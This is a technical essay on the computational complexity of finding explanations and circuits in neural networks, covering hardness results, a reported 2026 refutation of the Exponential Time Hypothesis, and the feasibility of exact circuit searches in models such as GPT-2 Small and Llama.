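| Diagrams with the same feature order | Either query | Number of diagrams and their width | FPT |
| Diagrams with different feature orders | Smallest sufficient reason | Number of diagrams, width and explanation size, all constant | coNP-hard |

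A proposed reason is easy to check for a decision tree, by deleting the branches that contradict the fixed features and testing whether all the remaining leaves give the same output. Enumerating sets of k features therefore puts the query in XP. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that it is W[2]-hard by a reduction from hitting set. They build a tree that outputs yes only when the features equal to 1 are exactly the members of one of the given sets, so it outputs no on the all-zeros input. A sufficient reason for that output must fix at least one member of every set at 0, because otherwise the free features could be chosen so that the features equal to 1 are exactly one of the sets, which would change the output.

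A decision list applies the first rule whose conditions hold. To find a smallest change that reverses the answer, an algorithm picks a rule that gives the opposite answer and flips the features needed to satisfy its conditions. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm must make one of that rule's conditions fail, so it tries flipping each suitable feature in turn. With at most *a* conditions per rule and at most *k* flips, the search has at most about *a*ᵏ branches, as in the vertex-cover method. For *a* = 3 and *k* = 10, that is 59,049 branches. The full running time is proportional to *a*ᵏ times the square of the list's size.

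The same two parameters do not make sufficient reasons tractable to find. A list of rules with three conditions each, all returning yes, can encode a formula that is true when any of its terms is true. The empty set is a sufficient reason for a yes exactly when the list returns yes on every input, and deciding whether it does is coNP-complete. Unlike a smallest change, which needs only one input on which the answer differs, a sufficient reason must guarantee the answer for every input that agrees with it.

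Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding sufficient reasons is FPT in the number of rules, using a general theorem about logical circuits. The theorem's parameter is rank-width, a measure of structural complexity related to treewidth. For m rules, they bound the rank-width by 3 · 2³ᵐ, which is already 1,536 for three rules, so the proof does not supply a practical algorithm.

For ordered diagrams, the difficulty depends on whether they share a feature order. If s diagrams of width w test the features in the same order, an algorithm can process them together and track at most wˢ combinations of nodes at each step. Two diagrams with different orders can encode satisfiability. Ordyniak and colleagues give each occurrence of a variable in the formula its own copy. One diagram reads the copies clause by clause and checks that every clause is true, and the other reads them variable by variable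 and checks that all copies of a variable agree. Each diagram has to store very little information, so its width is constant. A majority of two requires both diagrams to output yes, so the pair outputs yes on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### Shapley values in binarized networks

A sufficient reason either includes a feature or leaves it out. Shapley values instead give each feature a score, and they are the basis of the widely used explanation method SHAP. Let V(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i is

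φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. It is the average effect of fixing feature i when all d features become fixed one after another in a random order.

In the opening example, the network outputs 1 if A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. If each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is ⅜. When all three features are 1, A has a Shapley value of 11/24, and B and C have 1/12 each. The values add up to ⅝, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average.

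Averaging over all inputs is harder than looking for a single counterexample, and high-precision weights make even small models difficult. Marzouk and colleagues note that earlier work found exact Shapley values intractable for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. Barceló and colleagues found that counting the inputs a perceptron accepts after some features are fixed is #P-complete in general but takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers.

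Marzouk and colleagues therefore turned to binarized networks and proved three results:

- With depth as the parameter, computing Shapley values is para-NP-hard. One hidden layer is enough, because such a network can encode any formula made of clauses.
- With width as the parameter, the problem is in XP.
- With width and a threshold R as parameters, it is FPT at any depth and for any number of input features.

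R bounds the number of incoming signals needed to switch on a neuron. The running time contains the factor R^W, where W is the width. For W = 10, this factor is 59,049 if R = 3 and about 10¹⁷ if R = 50. Without a limit on R, the threshold can grow with the number of incoming signals, so bounding width alone gives only XP. Engineers have some control over R, since Jia and Rinard constrained it during training in earlier work to make verification faster.

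The algorithm converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables with one for each input feature, which makes averaging fast. The averages can be taken over a given dataset, over independent features, or over any distribution that is itself a tensor train. In a simplified picture, an algorithm that reads the features one at a time needs only a running count, capped at R, for each neuron in the first hidden layer. There are at most (R + 1)^W combinations of counts, a bound that grows with the width W but not with the number of features. Once the algorithm knows the final counts, it can compute the rest of the network directly.

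The running counts also work for sufficient reasons in binarized networks, by a direct argument. To check a proposed reason, an algorithm lists every combination of counts that the free features can produce and tests whether all of them lead to the same output. To find a smallest reason, it must track, after each feature, every possible set of combinations and the fewest fixed features that produce it. Finding a smallest reason is therefore FPT for R and hidden width together. It can take much more computation than Shapley values, because the number of such sets can reach 2 to the power (R + 1)^W. For R = 2, that is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, with three neurons per layer and 2⁸¹ with four.

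## What the hardness results assume

Each hardness proof shows that a fast algorithm would refute some conjecture about computation, so the result depends on that conjecture. Three conjectures matter for circuit discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implies that FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, clique would have a polynomial-time algorithm for every k. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are therefore the safest.

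| Conjecture | Status in December 2026 | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | No polynomial-time algorithm for the local queries, even with four layers or width 3; no approximation scheme for the smallest circuit |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Open | No FPT algorithm for circuit size, alone or with the other eleven quantities |
| ETH | Refuted | Lower bounds on the exponent for checking networks with few real-valued inputs |

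Adolfi and colleagues use only the first two conjectures, so their theorems would hold even if ETH were false. Patching and necessary circuits are W[2]-hard, so ruling out fixed-parameter tractable algorithms for them requires only FPT ≠ W[2], which is a weaker assumption than FPT ≠ W[1] because W[2] contains W[1]. But the claim that the global query cannot be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time requires NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

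If FPT equaled W[1], bounding depth would still not make circuit search tractable, as long as P ≠ NP. It would be unclear whether bounding circuit size does. The hardness proof reduces the clique problem to circuit search, and using a fast clique algorithm to find small circuits would require a reduction in the other direction.

### The refutation of ETH

ETH concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals per clause. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this bound, along with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

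2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and this proof too has a computer-checked version. Both algorithms also count satisfying assignments.

2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but here that happens very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be 0.97n for a million variables and would not fall to n/2 until there were 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, variables.

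The actual algorithm shows a gain only on much larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the faster version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat it. The same post lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

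### Why FPT ≠ W[1] is still open

The argument from ETH to FPT ≠ W[1] reduces three-colouring to clique. Three-colouring is the problem of colouring the n points of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. ETH implies that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. The reduction divides the points into k equal groups, each with at most 3^(n/k) valid colourings. The new graph has one vertex for each of these colourings, and an edge joins two vertices if they come from different groups and their colourings do not clash. A clique of size k in the new graph gives a valid colouring of the original graph.

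With n = 60 and k = 6, each group has at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings, so the new graph has at most 354,294 vertices. In general, it has at most N = k · 3^(n/k) vertices. For any fixed k, an FPT algorithm for clique that runs in time f(k) · N^c would colour the original graph in about 3^(cn/k) steps, ignoring factors that depend only on k. A large enough k would make cn/k as small a fraction of n as desired, contradicting ETH.

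This argument turns a fast clique algorithm into a fast colouring algorithm, but it doesn't show how to turn a fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast clique algorithm. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would therefore remove a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] without disproving it.

The refutation does settle the status of a smaller class, M[1], which lies between FPT and W[1]. Its standard problem is satisfiability for formulas with at most k · log₂ N variables, where N is the length of the input, including any padding. Molter (2026) describes the known result that FPT ≠ M[1] if and only if a version of ETH, strongly uniform ETH, holds. This version rules out only algorithms for which one can compute, for any j, how large n must be before the exponent drops below n/j.

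The new running time has such a cutoff, so strongly uniform ETH is false and M[1] equals FPT. This also follows from comparing the new algorithm with brute force, which takes N^k steps to try every assignment to k · log₂ N variables. Above the cutoff for j = k, the new algorithm's exponent is at most log₂ N, so the exponential part of its running time is at most N. Below the cutoff, that part is bounded by a function of k alone.

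The same method fails for clique because the clauses are long and numerous. In a graph with 10,000 vertices, 14 bits are enough to name a vertex, so 140 variables can name ten of them. Each clause forbids one pair of vertices without an edge from filling two particular positions among the ten, which takes 28 literals. If most pairs of vertices have no edge, there are about 4.5 billion such clauses. Splitting one of them into clauses of three literals adds 25 variables, so splitting them all brings the total to more than 100 billion. The new algorithm's running time depends on this larger number.

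How much confidence FPT ≠ W[1] still deserves is a matter of judgement. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, gives two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and a theorem shows that such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Gasarch had written two years earlier that no theorem of this kind supported ETH or two other popular conjectures. AI systems have since refuted all three conjectures.

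FPT ≠ W[1] is better supported in this respect. An FPT algorithm for clique would also give an FPT algorithm for deciding whether a nondeterministic single-tape Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that can guess) accepts its input within k steps. Such an algorithm would have to predict the outcome of short computations by arbitrary machines without trying all their guesses. This seems implausible but has not been ruled out by proof, and the case for P ≠ NP rests on the same kind of argument.

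One proposed replacement for ETH is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms save less than this, so they don't contradict SH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that SH recovers many ETH-based lower bounds with a slightly smaller exponent. However, the colouring argument does not derive FPT ≠ W[1] from SH, because saving a fixed power in the exponent would require k to grow like a power of n, and f(k) could then be enormous.

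Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1]. The underlying problem is to find a clique with one vertex from each row of a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid. Trying every choice takes kᵏ, or 2^(k log k), steps, and the hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^o(k log k). But this is a stronger assumption than FPT ≠ W[1], and Szeider proposed it only after ETH was refuted, so it adds little independent evidence for FPT ≠ W[1].

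### How fast the exponent must grow

ETH implied more than FPT ≠ W[1]. It ruled out any clique algorithm running in f(k) · n^o(k) time, so the exponent had to grow in proportion to k. As Fortnow points out, such a consequence may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it.

The loss also affects circuit search. In the clique networks, a circuit of u neurons corresponds to a clique of about √(2u) vertices, so ETH ruled out a local circuit search with an exponent that grows more slowly than √u. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only a constant exponent. It still allows a clique algorithm that takes about n^(log₂ k) steps. For n = 10,000 and k = 8, that would be 10¹² steps, compared with 10³² for enumeration. Nobody has found such an algorithm. The k × k Clique Hypothesis would rule it out, and Brunner and colleagues note that November's faster clique algorithm does not affect that hypothesis.

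### What the new algorithm does for circuit search

Because the local query is in NP, one can translate it into 3-SAT and apply the new algorithm. Whether this helps depends on the formula's size. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the global query but encodes the network's calculation only once. Each connection takes roughly b² logic gates if numbers have b bits, and checking the circuit's size limit takes a number of gates proportional to n, the number of neurons.

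The Tseitin encoding, which Brunner and colleagues use in their proofs, assigns a variable to each gate's output and adds a few short clauses that force the variable to equal that output. For m connections, the formula has on the order of m · b² + n variables.

In a sparse network, where m is at most a fixed multiple of n and b is constant, the formula's size is proportional to n, so the new algorithm answers the local query in 2^o(n) time. ETH would have ruled this out, because the three-layer vertex-cover network is sparse when each vertex of the graph has at most three edges, and ETH implied that finding a smallest vertex cover takes exponential time even on those graphs. The encoding also preserves the number of solutions, so the algorithm can count the sufficient circuits of bounded size in 2^o(n) time.

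Limiting the bits per weight is as important as limiting the connections. The width-3 network built from a list of numbers has only a few connections per neuron, but its weights may need as many bits as the list has numbers, which makes the formula much larger than the network. That network is based on the subset sum problem. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not improve on the best method for subset sum, which still takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

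The formula can grow only a little before the gain disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding of connectedness needs about n log n variables, which is enough to cancel the gain. Ablation has a similar requirement, since some path from an input to an output must remain, but the layers of an MLP allow a smaller encoding. The formula can mark the neurons reachable from the input one layer at a time, using a number of gates proportional to m.

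In a dense network, the connections alone make the formula too large. A network with ten layers of 100 neurons has 1,000 neurons and 90,000 connections. Even with one variable per connection and a hidden constant of 1, the running time would be about 2^90,000, compared with 2^1,000 for trying every subset of neurons. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports the same division for the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The refutation gives a 2^o(n) algorithm when the number of clauses is proportional to n, but evidently has no implications for the general case.

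A direct argument suggests that no algorithm of this kind exists for dense networks with many outputs, but this is not a published theorem. Molter lists a lower bound that would hold even if ETH were false. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm solves satisfiability with clauses of any length in 2^o(v) steps times a polynomial in the formula's length, where v is the number of variables and one can compute how large v must be for a given saving to apply. The proof uses the encoding above, which represents ten vertices with 140 variables.

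Such a formula can be turned into the three-layer network used earlier for necessary circuits, with two changes. The extra neuron z is removed, and the output neuron for each variable now checks that the circuit keeps the variable or its negation. With a budget of v hidden neurons, the circuit must keep exactly one of each pair, so a sufficient circuit corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The network has only h = 2v removable neurons, so an algorithm that searched their subsets in 2^o(h) time, again with a computable cutoff and a polynomial factor, would imply FPT = W[1].

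Even for sparse networks, the gain has no practical value. A network of n neurons with four connections each and 4-bit numbers needs about 64n variables. If the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithm would be faster than a search through all 2ⁿ subsets only once n reached about 2^1,800,000.

### Fixed-parameter tractable does not mean fast

The collapse of M[1] is an extreme example of an FPT result with no practical use. For k = 2, the algorithm given above saves no time over exhaustive search until the input reaches a cutoff, and by Szeider's calculation OpenAI's version still searches exhaustively at 2¹³¹⁰⁷⁰ variables. The bound f(2) on the running time below the cutoff is therefore at least 2 to the power 2¹³¹⁰⁷⁰, which the definition of FPT allows. Searching the 2²⁰ subsets of a 20-neuron region is also FPT, but takes minutes.

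W[1]-hardness is equally uninformative about small values of k, because it describes how the running time grows as k increases. A clique of size 3 is a triangle, and fast matrix multiplication finds one in about n^2.37 steps.

Triangles are easy to find even without matrix multiplication. In a clique network with 10,000 hidden neurons, the circuit for a triangle has six hidden neurons. Trying every set of six neurons at a billion sets per second would take about 44,000 years, but checking every set of three vertices at the same rate would take less than three minutes.

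For an ordinary network, the time each run takes matters more than the complexity class at these sizes. Finding two neurons among 10,000 whose joint removal changes the output takes at most about 50 million runs, or 14 hours at a thousand runs a second. Allowing a third neuron raises the time to about five years.

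## Which tractable cases match real analyses

An algorithm that is fast when some quantity is small helps only if that quantity is small in the networks people study. The networks in recent studies range from some with six hidden neurons, where a computer can try every circuit, to language models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, where even trying every pair would take months.

### Sizes in current studies

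A standard test for circuit methods is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence where John gives something to Mary and must supply the name "Mary". In 2022, researchers traced the first circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 Small. That circuit is now of historical interest, but researchers still use the task and the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) covers IOI and three other tasks, on GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

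*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and compares three kinds of unit: components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), single MLP neurons, and features. Features are patterns that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, extracts from a model's activations.

In the table, the XOR network comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the MNIST network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the GPT-2 circuits from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and the last row from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Connections run between components, and each attention head has separate incoming connections for its query, key and value.

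| Network | Units | Number of units | Layers | Widest layer | Circuit | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network | Neurons and connections | 6 hidden neurons, 18 connections | 2 hidden | 3 neurons | Varies | All 4 |
| MNIST network | Neurons | 34 | 2 hidden, 1 output | 13 neurons | 13 to 16 neurons | 3 images |
| GPT-2 Small | Connections | 32,491 | 12 | 13 components | About 1,200 connections | Prompts for one task |
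| Llama-3.1-8B | Connections | About 1.6 million | 32 | 33 components | About 80,000 connections | Prompts for one or two tasks |
| Gemma 2 2B | Components | 234 | 26 | 9 components | 23 components | 1,000 prompts |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP neurons | 229,376 | 28 | 8,192 neurons | About 22,900 neurons | 1,000 prompts |
| Gemma 2 2B | Features | Tens of thousands per layer | 26 | Tens of thousands | Top 10 per cent | 1,000 prompts |
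| Weight-sparse transformer | Neurons and channels | Thousands | At least 11 | Thousands | 12 units, 9 connections | Prompts for one task |

The researchers chose several of these circuit sizes themselves, by scoring every unit and keeping the top 5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and the top 10 per cent for Gemma and Llama-3.2-3B. These sizes therefore don't show how small a working circuit could be. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that got every test prompt right, and a three-connection circuit that got 86.7 per cent right.

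The next table lists an exact search that is possible in each setting. The times assume a thousand runs per second, which is optimistic for the larger models.

| Network and units | Search | Runs for one input | Time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR network | Every choice of connections | 262,144 | 4 minutes | All circuits that work on the input |
| MNIST network | Every subset of the 24 hidden neurons | 16.8 million | 5 hours | A smallest circuit for the input |
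| GPT-2 Small, connections | Every subset of an 11-connection region | 2,048 | 2 seconds | A smallest circuit within the region |
| Llama-3.1-8B, connections | Binary search | About 21 | Under a second | A circuit of any size with one breaking point |
| Gemma 2 2B, components | Removal of every set of up to three | 2.1 million | 36 minutes | A smallest ablation set, if three components are enough |
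| Llama-3.2-3B, neurons | Sorting the last MLP block | 1 | Under a second | A smallest ablation set within that block |
| Gemma 2 2B, features | Removal of every subset of a 20-feature region | 1.05 million | 17 minutes | A smallest ablation set within the region |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Every subset of the 12-unit circuit | 4,096 | 4 seconds | Whether part of the circuit is enough |

The time each test takes can matter as much as the number of tests. In the MNIST experiments, a greedy search with a formal verifier took about ten minutes to run 34 tests, or 18 seconds each. At that rate, checking all 16.8 million circuits would take nearly ten years.

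### Trying every circuit

The XOR network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. Its six hidden neurons have 64 subsets, and its 18 connections have 262,144. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that 85 circuits in one such network computed XOR perfectly. Since 85 is more than 64, some of these circuits use the same neurons and differ only in their connections. Queries that select only neurons, like those of Adolfi and colleagues, would not distinguish them.

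The experimenters then tried to read each of the 85 circuits as a logical formula by assigning a gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 536 per circuit. In one example, a neuron received the NAND and the NOR of the network's two inputs. It could be read as an OR gate or as a copy of the NAND signal, because those two readings differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens.

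Repeating the experiment with other random seeds gave an average of 52 perfect circuits per network. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average to 29. Training one network on several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits.

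The same paper includes a network trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons before three narrow layers. The full network has far too many possible circuits to enumerate, so the experimenters searched only its narrow end, which has 21 connections, and found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the first part of the network can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

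Testing on more inputs does not necessarily single out one circuit. In a small 2026 replication, experimenters trained another XOR network with two hidden layers and again found several perfect circuits, many of which did not contain one another. They compared the best two on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). When the network was trained with noise, the tests did not settle which circuit was better. When it was trained without noise, one circuit withstood noise better and the other did better far from the training inputs.

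Perfect circuits are common enough in these networks that random guessing would soon find one. At least one in about 3,100 choices of connections gives a perfect circuit in the XOR network, and at least one in about 650 does in the narrow end of the digit network. But guessing would not find the smallest perfect circuit, and the researcher would still have no reason to prefer the one it found to the others.

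GPT-2 Small is too large for a full count, but repeated searches also find different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the two perfect IOI circuits shared only 96 connections. The search method that found them penalized reusing connections from earlier circuits. Twenty such searches produced circuits averaging 929 connections and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together, the circuits used 7,382 connections, only 11 of which appeared in all twenty.

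### How each parameter fares

Depth is moderate in practice, at 26 to 36 layers in the models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. But the circuit query is NP-hard even with four layers, so limiting depth helps only together with another limit.

Width is large when the units are neurons. Treating each head and MLP block as one unit reduces it from thousands to nine in Gemma 2 2B. Even then, a layer-by-layer search saves time only when different choices of units lead to the same activations. In a transformer, the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier components, and two choices will rarely give exactly the same sum. After ten layers of nine components, the algorithm might have to store 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, different vectors.

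Enumeration by circuit size is infeasible for most published circuits. Gemma 2 2B has about 4 × 10³¹ sets of 23 components. Even the 12-unit circuit in the weight-sparse transformer is too large to find by trying every set of 12 among thousands of units. The researchers found it by pruning, and exhaustive search is useful only after that, to check whether a smaller part of the circuit is sufficient.

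The number of prompts has little effect on how hard the search is, since one input is enough for NP-hardness and each further prompt adds only one run per test. It has a large effect on which circuit the search finds. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments of *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on one task was not faithful to a second task, but a circuit of the same size found on an equal mix of the two was faithful to both. A method that estimates the importance of connections also found different IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small when only the names in the prompts changed.

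A small region is the easiest limit for researchers to impose themselves. For example, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* took the 11 connections common to all twenty circuits and searched them exhaustively for the smallest circuit that still worked. The search found the three-connection circuit, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output.

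Checking every set of three connections in the whole model would take about 180 years per prompt. A much faster search may be possible, because a connection can carry information about the prompt to the output only if it lies on a path from the input to the output within the set. A direct count gives about 92,000 sets of three in which every connection meets this condition. Testing them all would take a minute and a half per prompt and would show whether a better three-connection circuit of this kind exists outside the region. The saving shrinks as circuits grow, because each further step in a path can pass through any of more than a hundred components.

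### Do the theorems apply to transformers?

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results bear on neuron-level searches in transformers because transformers contain MLPs, but a transformer could contain an MLP block without the search being hard. Such a block has only one hidden layer, and in an MLP with one hidden layer and one output, sorting the neurons by their contributions finds a smallest circuit for a single input.

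Two blocks in a row close the gap. The following is a direct argument, not a published theorem, and it rebuilds the clique network inside a transformer whose attention heads write nothing:

1. The first MLP block has a neuron for each vertex of the graph, which writes 1 to its own channel of the residual stream.
2. The second MLP block has a neuron for each edge. It reads the channels for the edge's two vertices and outputs 1 only if both are 1.
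3. The model adds up the edge neurons' outputs and gives the answer "yes" if the total is above s − ½, where s = k(k − 1)/2.

If the graph has at least s edges, the whole model outputs "yes". A circuit of at most k + s neurons produces the same output only if its vertex neurons represent a clique of size k, so the query is W[1]-hard for transformers with two blocks.

Real transformers differ from this one in two minor ways. They rescale the residual stream before each block, but a channel with a very large constant value keeps the scale almost fixed. Many also use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, but multiplying a neuron's input by a large number and dividing its output by the same number makes GELU behave almost exactly like ReLU. These two adjustments introduce small errors, which the margin of ½ can absorb.

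The theorems describe how running time grows across ever larger networks with weights chosen to make the search hard, so they do not determine how long a search takes in one released model. They also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly on each input. Studies of language models usually require high average accuracy or a similar probability for the right word, and many replace units outside the circuit with average values instead of zeros. The proofs do not automatically apply under these different criteria.

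Some of the algorithms carry over more easily than the hardness proofs. Brute force over a region needs no change. Sorting works for the neurons of the last MLP block because, for a given prompt, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and only a final normalisation and the readout follow. In Llama models, the normalisation applies fixed weights to the stream's channels and divides the whole stream by one positive number, and this division cannot change which of two words the model scores higher.

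Suppose we want the fewest neurons in the last block whose removal makes Llama-3.2-3B prefer "John" to "Mary". One run gives how much each of the block's 8,192 neurons contributes to "Mary" over "John". If removing neurons in this block can flip the preference, removing them from the largest contribution down flips it with the fewest removals. But if the same set of neurons has to flip the preference on many prompts, the problem can encode hitting set, and sorting no longer solves it.

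### Coarser units

Grouping neurons into heads and MLP blocks reduces the number of units by a factor of 300 to 1,000 in the models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which makes some searches feasible. Removing every pair of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B would take about ten months per prompt, while removing every set of up to three components in Gemma 2 2B takes 36 minutes. The same search takes about three days in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,188 components, the most of any model in that study.

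Circuit search is still hard in principle when the units are coarse. Consider a transformer layer with one attention head for each vertex of a graph, where each head writes 1 to its own channel. The layer's MLP block counts the edges whose two heads are present, and the model outputs "yes" if there are at least k(k−1)/2, the number of edges in a clique of k vertices. If the graph has at least that many edges, a circuit of k heads and the MLP block matches the model only if the heads' vertices form a clique. So even with one layer and whole components as units, the search is W[1]-hard in the number of units in the circuit. Coarse units help in practice only because there are fewer candidates to search.

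Finding a sufficient circuit of components gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest neuron-level circuit, because all the neurons inside those components also form a sufficient circuit. The bound may be very loose, since a single MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons.

A negative result for a whole block does not carry over to its individual neurons. Suppose the output is 1 when a sum is positive, the rest of the model contributes ½, and one MLP block has two neurons that contribute 1 and −1. Removing the block leaves the sum at ½, so the output stays 1. Removing only the first neuron lowers the sum to −½ and changes the output.

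Experiments confirm that the choice of unit affects what a circuit can explain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a separate circuit for each prompt, then collected the units that appeared for at least half the prompts in a task. These shared units made up 89 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit when the units were components scored with EAP-IG, but only 4 per cent when the units were neurons.

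The component circuits were much less specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29 points for neurons. Features in Gemma 2 2B resembled neurons on both measures, so they did not combine the advantages of components and neurons.

One reason is that the component circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These 17 would be a natural region for an exact search. They have 131,072 subsets, so testing the removal of each subset on the study's 200 evaluation prompts for one task would take about 26 million runs, or about seven hours at a thousand runs a second. Searching all six tasks would take just under two days and would find, for each task, the smallest group of these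 components whose removal disrupts it.

### Does training make the search easier?

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that training makes circuits easier to find, but the answer depends on the kind of structure it produces.

Redundancy is common, as the enumeration experiments show, but training may not be the cause. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also found several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a mathematical reason for redundancy. If a large model is approximately linear, so that each connection adds roughly its own amount to the output, it has so many subsets of connections that very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. This argument proves that alternative circuits exist under that assumption, but it doesn't give a fast way to find the smallest.

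Monotonicity, the property that adding units never breaks a working circuit, would help much more, because the guarantees for greedy search and blocking sets depend on it. The IOI results in GPT-2 Small suggest that it fails there when removed connections are set to zero. Removing the three core connections from the circuits the experimenters had found left an average accuracy of 52.3 per cent, while removing the same three from the full model left 31.2 per cent. If monotonicity held, the reduced full model would do at least as well as the damaged circuits, because it contains all of them.

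An accuracy of 52.3 per cent is close to guessing between two names, so these figures alone might reflect damaged circuits that are right by luck. A further experiment makes that less likely. The experimenters split IOI into its two sentence patterns and, for each pattern, found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections. If monotonicity held, the full model without those connections would also have been accurate on both patterns.

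The same experiment gives some evidence of another helpful property, small blocking sets. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Testing connections one at a time would miss this, and testing every pair in the model would take about six days per prompt. Small blocking sets are less useful without monotonicity, though, because a smaller circuit could work even if it contained no connection from such a set.

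Models can also be trained to have structure that helps the search. The 12-unit circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* determines whether a Python string should close with a single or double quotation mark. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Checking whether eight or fewer of the 41 would be enough takes about 123 million runs, or 34 hours per prompt.

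Another circuit in the same study, with seven units and four connections, counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text. The researchers used it to predict, correctly, that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. However, they manually removed leftover units after pruning and spent about a day on each circuit. Their models take a lot of compute to train, and they have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

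A more direct measurement would be to compute the smallest circuit exactly in many trained networks the size of the MNIST network and compare its size with that of the circuits found by greedy search and other heuristics. If the gap stayed small as the networks grew, finding small circuits in trained networks would be easier than in the worst case in a way that matters to researchers.

In larger models, one could add random units to working circuits and record how often the circuits stop working. This would measure how far the model is from monotone. Repeating the test with zero, average and patched values would show which replacement brings the guarantees closest to holding. One could also sample random subsets of each size and record the share that work, to see whether redundancy extends to small circuits or only to large ones.

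One could isolate the effect of training by encoding the local query as a satisfiability problem for trained networks of different sizes and for copies with their weights shuffled within each layer, then comparing how quickly the solver's running time grows with network size. Slower growth for the trained networks would be evidence that they have structure that helps the solver, even if the parameter responsible is still unknown.
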